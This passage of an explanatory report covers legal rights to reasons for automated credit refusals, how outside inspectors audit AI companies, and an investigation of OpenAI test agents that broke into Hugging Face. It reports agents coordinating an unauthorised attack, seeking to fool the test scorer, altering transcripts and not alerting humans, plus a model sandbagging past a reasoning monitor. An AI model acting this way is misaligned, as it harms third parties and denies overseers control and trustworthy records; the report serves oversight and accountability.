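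The safeguards also limit experiments by outsiders. From GPT-6.2 on, if someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system removes the reasoning that followed it. So a tester can't keep the model's old reasoning fixed, change the instruction before it, and see whether the advice changes. She can still delete the instruction and start a new conversation if she controls the system prompt.

### A refused applicant in Europe

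The legal right to reasons is older than reasoning models, and it depends on what was decided about a person, whatever kind of program was involved. The loan applicant described earlier, whose score of 0.80 fell short of the bank's minimum of 0.85, has a much stronger claim to an explanation than the savings customer. Suppose she lives in Vienna and the program refused her application for €10,000 without any employee looking at it.

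The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The bank normally has a month to reply. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether those words meant a general description of how the program works or reasons for the individual result.

The EU's Court of Justice largely answered this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found she might not be able to pay. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either well enough to contest the decision.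 The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed eight years earlier.

The credit agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim cannot simply refuse access, but must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much, if any, the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian law conflicted with the GDPR because it generally denied access when an answer would endanger a trade secret.

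The clearest gap in this right is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court closed part of the gap by treating a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself if the lender relies on it heavily. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further for ordinary consumer loans. Under national laws implementing it, due to apply from 20 November 2026, a refused applicant can demand a clear explanation, give her own view and have a person review the result whenever the assessment involved automated processing of her data, even if an employee took part.

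Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists programs that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it would add little for this applicant. It could matter more to someone whom a manager turned down for a job after an AI system ranked the candidates.

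People may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's original proposal did this by delaying parts of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the delayed parts include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that, until those rules apply, there is no high-risk system whose role it has to explain, and a court may have to decide.

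The applicant might learn from a letter that she scored 0.80, that the bank requires 0.85, that the program used her income, debts and address, and that she would have passed with €2,000 less debt. She could understand this and act on it. If the bank had counted a debt she had already repaid, she could also point that out and ask an employee to review the decision.

The letter could still leave out a penalty for living in a poor district. But its reference to her address might make her suspicious, and she could ask whether she would have passed with the same finances and an address across town. The Court's ruling gives her a good argument that the bank should answer. To verify the answer, she would need the data protection authority to examine the program, or someone to enter her application again with only the address changed.

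### The letter an American lender sends

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must normally notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give its specific principal reasons or tell her that she may request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not specific enough. Regulation B, which implements the Act, makes no exception for programs too complex for the lender to understand. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy of the report, the credit score the lender used, and the main factors that lowered that score.

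The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe the factors it actually considered. It also accepts more than one way of choosing those reasons. The lender may compare the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and give as reasons the factors on which she fell furthest below that group's average.

Suppose an American lender gives points for income and low debt, and requires 65 in total. The figures are invented.

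| | Income | Low debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Average of people who barely passed | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Average of all applicants | 46 | 22 | 68 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 8 points short on debt and 2 points ahead on income, so the letter would give debt as the reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 6 points short on income and only 2 on debt, so the letter would list income first. Both letters would be accurate and lawful, but they would give her different ideas of what to do. Shapley values also depend on the comparison group.

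The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her either. It can write "length of employment" and leave her to guess that hers was too short. She will probably guess that correctly, but she probably won't guess that a program lowered her score because she earns more than $90,000.

### Reasons when the lender uses a language model

These laws assume that the lender can find out why its program refused someone, which it can if the program is a points system. But suppose the bank gives each application to a language model from an outside developer, which reasons for several thousand tokens and returns "refuse". The bank has only its instructions to the model, the application, the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. Like the savings customer, it can't compare the summary with the original reasoning.

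If the summary gives the applicant's debts as the reason, the bank could honestly repeat that in its letter and still be wrong about "the procedure and principles actually applied". The full chain of thought might also omit the real cause, so the bank would do better to rerun the application with a smaller debt, a different address or a different name. It could also use an open-weight model and keep the full chain of thought, or make the decision with a points system and use the language model only to read documents.

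Even if the developer gave the bank everything, the bank could not satisfy the Court of Justice by forwarding it all to the applicant, because the Court requires a concise explanation that she can understand. The explanation is meant to help her contest the decision, and a short letter about the repaid debt does that better than 5,000 tokens of reasoning. An inspector checking whether the program penalises poor districts needs all of the material, including what the letter leaves out.

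The savings customer gets much less from these laws. The assistant recommended an account and left the choice to her, which would not normally count as a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, so neither European data protection law nor American credit law gives her a right to the reasons for the recommendation. Her best legal argument would probably come from consumer law against hidden advertising, which might force the company to disclose its fee from B's bank. Knowing about the fee would help her judge the advice more than the summary would.

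## What access do outside inspectors need, and what do they get?

The savings customer can't delete the hidden line from the system prompt, read the assistant's full reasoning or examine its activations. Outside inspectors with enough access could do all of this for her and publish the results. She would no longer need to understand the model, but she would have to trust that the inspectors are competent, have examined the version she uses, and are free to publish bad news.

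Trust in inspectors can be unwarranted too. A favourable report gives the customer good reason to trust the assistant only if the inspectors would have written a different one about a bad assistant. If the company lets them test the assistant only with a neutral system prompt, even honest and skilful inspectors will miss the effect of the line about account B. She therefore needs to know what the company let the inspectors see and publish.

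### What each kind of access makes it possible to learn

| What inspectors can examine | A question it helps them answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs, with control over the system prompt | How often does the assistant recommend the worse account when that bank pays a fee? |
| The full chain of thought | Does the assistant mention the fee in its reasoning, and does the summary leave that out? |
| Activations and weights | Does the assistant use information about the fee that it never writes down? |
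| Training data and code | Did the developer train the assistant to praise the bank? |
| Staff and internal records | Did anyone at the company know, and what did they do about it? |

Inspectors may not need all of these. One email about the fee could expose the arrangement with B's bank without anyone examining the model's activations. But a company may not know about a fault that its own training caused, in which case inspectors won't find it in the company's emails.

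Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the standard case against relying on outputs alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Most outside audits of leading models did so at the time. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they may miss the ones that cause a failure. If they see only the final output, they also can't test the parts of a product separately, so they can't tell whether the model is safe or a filter is blocking its bad answers.

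Auditors who can use the weights can compute gradients to find changes to a prompt that push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing which prompts will. They can also alter the model's activations directly, or fine-tune it (train it a little further). If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is enough to make a model explain how to build a weapon, it had learned to refuse such requests but still had the knowledge. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results, which help auditors decide where to look.

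The case for white-box access has become stronger since 2024 because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this particularly weakens black-box tests for deception. Inspectors who can read a model's activations at least have a chance of detecting that it has recognised the test.

METR asks for even more access so that inspectors can find out why a model misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR's July 2026 framework for investigating incidents calls for inspectors to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Inspectors could then examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks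 or months.

In October, METR published a proposal for assessing a developer's AI agents more generally, to understand the worst outcomes they could plausibly cause. Inspectors running their own experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. Finished transcripts could only lead inspectors to suspect that a certain reward had taught a model to cheat. With the code and tools, they could test the suspicion by training another copy without that reward and seeing whether the cheating disappeared.

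### The risks of letting inspectors in

Companies have reasons to resist giving inspectors access. An evaluator who has read a developer's training code could take that knowledge to a job at a rival, and CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions that companies worry about this. Secrets could also be stolen from inspectors. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but future attackers may be more successful, and an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target.

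Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors would either send computations to those servers and receive gradients or activations, or work in a secure room under contracts with penalties for leaks. This protects the weights fairly well but does less to protect documents and conversations, because inspectors have to understand them to use them.

Another objection is that access is of little use without methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready to support it. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI companies seldom make standard claims about safety that anyone could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment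 tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer commit to specific safety claims, which evaluators working inside the company then try to verify or falsify. "Our models are aligned" is too vague to check, but an inspector can search for counterexamples to "no model tried to disable its monitor during internal use in March". This gives the inspector a definite task even if nobody yet knows how to measure alignment in general. But the developer also has an incentive to choose claims that are easy to defend.

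### The four assessments at OpenAI

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: the research organisations METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading models' activations.

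In an announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

| Assessor | What it assesses | What it can use | Main limits |
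|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and rewards, reasoning, flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
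| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One training run |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. As thezvi quotes the agreement, they will assess four claims: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it in internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. In OpenAI's own tests, a monitor reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning missed most of the model's deliberate underperformance, which gives reason to doubt the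 fourth claim, at least for that model.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, but Apollo will find it hard to tell if OpenAI breaks it, since an embarrassing training record may well contain trade secrets too.

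Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. This matters because a company can run an excellent test and release the model regardless of the results.

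METR can choose what to look for within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. The largest run is a sensible place to start. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

A clean audit is weaker evidence when the inspector's scope is narrow. With the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean audit lowered her estimate of the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 4.5%, assuming she could search everywhere the behaviour might show up. If it would show up in only one place, and there is an even chance that this place is within her scope, her chance of finding it falls from 58% to 29%, and a clean audit lowers her estimate only to 7.3%. If her scope covers only a tenth of the possible places, her estimate falls only to 9.5%, and she has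 learned almost nothing about the model as a whole.

### How a finding reaches the public

The terms of publication affect how assessors can use information they learn from conversations. In an invented example, an engineer tells Apollo's team that her colleagues stopped using a safety test after a model failed it. Apollo can't publish this based on the conversation alone. It can look for records that independently establish the fact, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

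Readers would then know that something was missing, though not what. If OpenAI did provide the attestation, readers would still be relying on the company's word. A formal statement is still better than a remark in a press release, because it commits the company to exact words that a former employee or a leaked document could later contradict.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one covering tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

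These terms are better than those METR and Redwood Research accepted a few months earlier. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations.

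If inspectors can't mention redactions, readers can't tell a complete report from one whose worst finding was removed. The right to mention them does little harm to a company whose redactions are reasonable, and it may help readers more than a modest increase in access would.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

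UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe the nature of each redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo until Apollo has involved the company.

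These terms apply only to the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level when Anthropic announced the system. Readers who hear that outside experts reviewed an Anthropic model therefore need to know which level those experts were at.

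As written, Anthropic's terms for METR are better for readers than OpenAI's terms for Apollo. They are broader, rely less on witnesses the company chooses, and let METR comment on redactions. But the agreements are recent, and how well both work depends on how the companies behave when an inspector finds something seriously embarrassing.

METR had published criticism of Anthropic under earlier arrangements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion. This is some evidence that METR's favourable reviews are credible, since it has also published an unfavourable one.

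Six people can examine only a little of what a large AI company produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic had compared its system to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

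A rough calculation supports him. OpenAI's simulation of Astra's conduct covered more than 54,000 programming tasks. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, six people working 40 hours a week would need about 37 weeks to read them all. Apollo has four months for everything. Inspectors therefore have to read a sample or have AI systems do much of the reading, and readers of their report need to know which they did.

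### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Many safety researchers complained that OpenAI's agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers talking to staff important because employees can point out what inspectors have overlooked.

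The approved list can hide a problem even if the company draws it up honestly. If 5 of 200 employees know about a fault in a model and the company picks 20 names at random, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will be on the list. A company would normally choose people who know about the topic under assessment, which makes the list more likely to include at least one of the five. But somebody who wanted to keep the fault quiet could leave all five off, and the inspectors would see a similar list of well-informed researchers in either case.

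None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. It concludes that an investigation is not truly independent when the company being investigated has the final say on so much of it.

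By December, the argument had shifted to what Apollo's pilot could establish. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If so, an honest report would say that Apollo could not answer some of its own questions. Apollo has secured the right to publish such a result, which matters because a company could otherwise present an inconclusive assessment as a favourable one.

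OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they can use a set procedure to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

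Both sides may be right about different questions. To find out whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs checkpoints, rewards and transcripts more than Slack. Someone who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning would almost certainly need both Slack and free conversation with staff. OpenAI has provided a good deal of access for studying its models and much less for studying its own conduct. Altman promised access like an employee's, which would naturally cover both.

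The dispute became more bitter because in October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had improperly shared information during a safety collaboration with outsiders. Thezvi calls this the ostensible reason and takes no position on whether it justified the dismissals.

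The three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, a co-author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and got no good answer.

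Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what rules applied to it. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and the researchers' criticism of the agreements could be right even if they broke a rule. Either way, employees who saw the dismissals may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, which would make a formal right to interview staff less useful.

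### Who pays the inspectors

Financial auditing shows how an inspector's other business with a client can compromise an inspection. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, and it approved accounts that concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

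AI evaluation has no comparable rule. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would fail.

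METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it free tokens and access to models. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need a developer's fee. But it still needs developers to invite it back, because nobody can evaluate an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

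This dependence can affect even evaluators who take no money. Several companies shared their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had to approve any non-public information in the public report. METR acknowledges that a company could withdraw without the public being told, and that its working relationships with the companies shaped the report. Such disclosure is unusual, and it lets readers allow for the problem, but they can't tell how large it was.

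Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. But its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so it works more like a specialist contractor than an auditor. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives customers little evidence beyond what Goodfire can and chooses to publish.

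### What the law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI linked its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and other AI companies signed in September 2026, but the accord has no legal force. A company can narrow an assessment or end it, and the inspectors can't go to court for access.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT, if the documents it requested don't establish whether the developer has complied with the Act, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide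 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers let the Commission choose what to investigate, whereas OpenAI's assessors could choose only within limits the company had agreed to. The public may still learn little about what the Commission finds, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. The powers are also for occasional use and do not create a permanent inspector inside each company.

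Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits. How much the public gains depends on details that the voluntary agreements leave to negotiation, above all what auditors may see and whether anyone outside the company sees their findings. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor still has the conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had when it audited Enron.

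California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. This registry could help a customer find out whether an auditor exists and has attracted complaints, but not whether the auditor saw the system prompt.

### What a report has to disclose

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* concludes that readers need to know what access auditors had to interpret an audit properly. *Audit Cards* (2025) turns this into a checklist based on 28 earlier works. The checklist covers six kinds of context to report: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods, the resources and access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. OpenAI likewise says that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim the test was designed to examine.

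The 2026 agreements suggest more specific questions, and readers should be wary of relying on a report that omits any of them.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim, the versions of the model and the dates |
| Access | What the inspectors examined, and what they requested but did not get |
| Staff | Who chose the people they interviewed, and whether others could approach them freely |
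| Evidence | Which findings they established themselves, and which rest on the company's attestation |
| Publication | Who could redact or block the report, on what grounds, and whether they did |
| Independence | Who paid, who approved the team, and what other business the parties have |
| Detection | How often the same methods find faults that somebody has planted |

Inspectors can provide most of this without revealing secrets. For its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR used unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to indicate wherever a conclusion depended on evidence the public could not see. Readers couldn't check that evidence, but they could tell which conclusions would be in doubt if it were wrong.

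Suppose an inspection team reports finding no attempt by a developer's models to disable their monitors. That result could come from a thorough search or a glance at a few transcripts. Readers could rely on it much more if the report also stated that the team had searched all the records of two named models for March, that the developer had provided everything the team requested, and that the same search had found 18 of 20 attempts planted by a colleague. If the search had found only 3 of the 20, a customer would have little more reason to trust those models than before the inspection.

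## What did outsiders learn when they inspected a serious failure?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack that reached the servers behind Hugging Face's public service between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were involved.

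Hugging Face's records could show what the agents had done to its servers, but not whether the agents had mistaken the attack for part of the test. As with the Anthropic agent that sent a false tip to the police, an honest mistake would be less worrying than deliberate misconduct.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, read the agents' reasoning and reported what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their investigation was separate from the two organisations' test of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer.

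They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and talked in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The team needed AI systems to do most of the reading, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to run them.

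OpenAI withheld the exact length of the transcripts, but many were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 3 million tokens, the whole set would contain about 3.9 billion, and one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need almost a century to finish. OpenAI's models could process the same amount in about ten minutes at the fastest rate the company allowed, 400 million tokens a minute.

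### How more data changed the findings

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and each time the team could conclude more.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, about 200 more later | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How many of the agents reasoned, but not how well they coordinated |
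| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Which projects the agents worked on together, and in what order |

On the second visit, the team checked how much of the activity the transcripts missed. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

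Another problem was that OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the set probably included too many agents that attacked and too few that did something else. The set can show how an attack unfolded, but it can't reliably show how many agents joined or refused.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This time the team traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. Wijk and colleagues conclude that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports only slightly more than 95%, since one miss in 100 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages the set doesn't cover. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the team estimates that it covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

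With the fuller data, the team corrected some mistakes. The team had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. On that visit the team also discovered that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which its first search for deception had missed.

If OpenAI had held the team to the original two days, the public would have received a report with no confident conclusions. The team got more data largely because it kept stating in its drafts what was missing. OpenAI first declined to assemble a complete set because doing so would take too long, but it provided most of what the team wanted after the 30% estimate.

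### What the agents' reasoning revealed

In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, and that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. The chains of thought contradict the first suggestion and complicate the second.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged this but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The team searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting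 a human, but none of them did.

The team checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents knew they were out of bounds, and did not measure how many did. It found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. Even with 30 transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the share of agents that had concluded this is about 10%. Some of the 700 agents may therefore have honestly misunderstood their task, but misunderstanding can't explain the incident as a whole.

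More surprisingly, the agents' main aim was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could fool it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had found a shortcut that could produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

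An investigator with access only to the agents' actions would have seen them taking data about hacking tests from a site that stores such data, and could reasonably have concluded that they were stealing answers. The agents' reasoning showed that many no longer needed answers. It also showed that the attack was pointless even as cheating. As far as the team could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed.

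To compare motives, the team had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels in detail, and they think the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. If 15 of the 60 belonged in the other group, the two motives would be about equally common. The shortcut is better evidence that the scorer mattered most, because agents that can already produce the flag have little reason to steal it.

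All this assumes that the agents' written reasoning is a good record of why they acted. It probably is for the planning, because the attack took days and involved many dependent steps, and models most need to write things down during that kind of work. The agents also discussed cheating openly, and the team found no evidence that they had tried to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer. But the motive an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. A direct test would be to run the agents again, tell some of them that the scorer checks only the flag, and see whether those agents still attack Hugging Face.

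### What the team could not examine

The team couldn't run that test on the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because they had no way to query it. It was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant outsiders could only read what the model had written, not experiment on it.

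The agreed scope excluded several questions that matter to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI. The team did not assess why OpenAI's safeguards failed, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned remedies would work. It also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The scope covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier signs during training and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. The embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November cover some of what was left out.

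OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others, and it says it wasn't always sure what the originals meant. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The team states at the top of the report that, except where noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

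The team also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this worry affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

### AI systems as analysts

The three investigators could read only selected passages themselves. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance or interest. Other agents then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and wrote reports. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators spot-checked them as best they could.

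The AI analysts made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. At least four of the ten results from the search for agents that had considered alerting a human were false alarms. The search for altered transcripts missed several cases that the team found in other ways.

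More subtly, the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not clearly say this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. Errors like this don't cancel out in a larger sample, because they all make the agents look better. Wijk and colleagues also suspect that the analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

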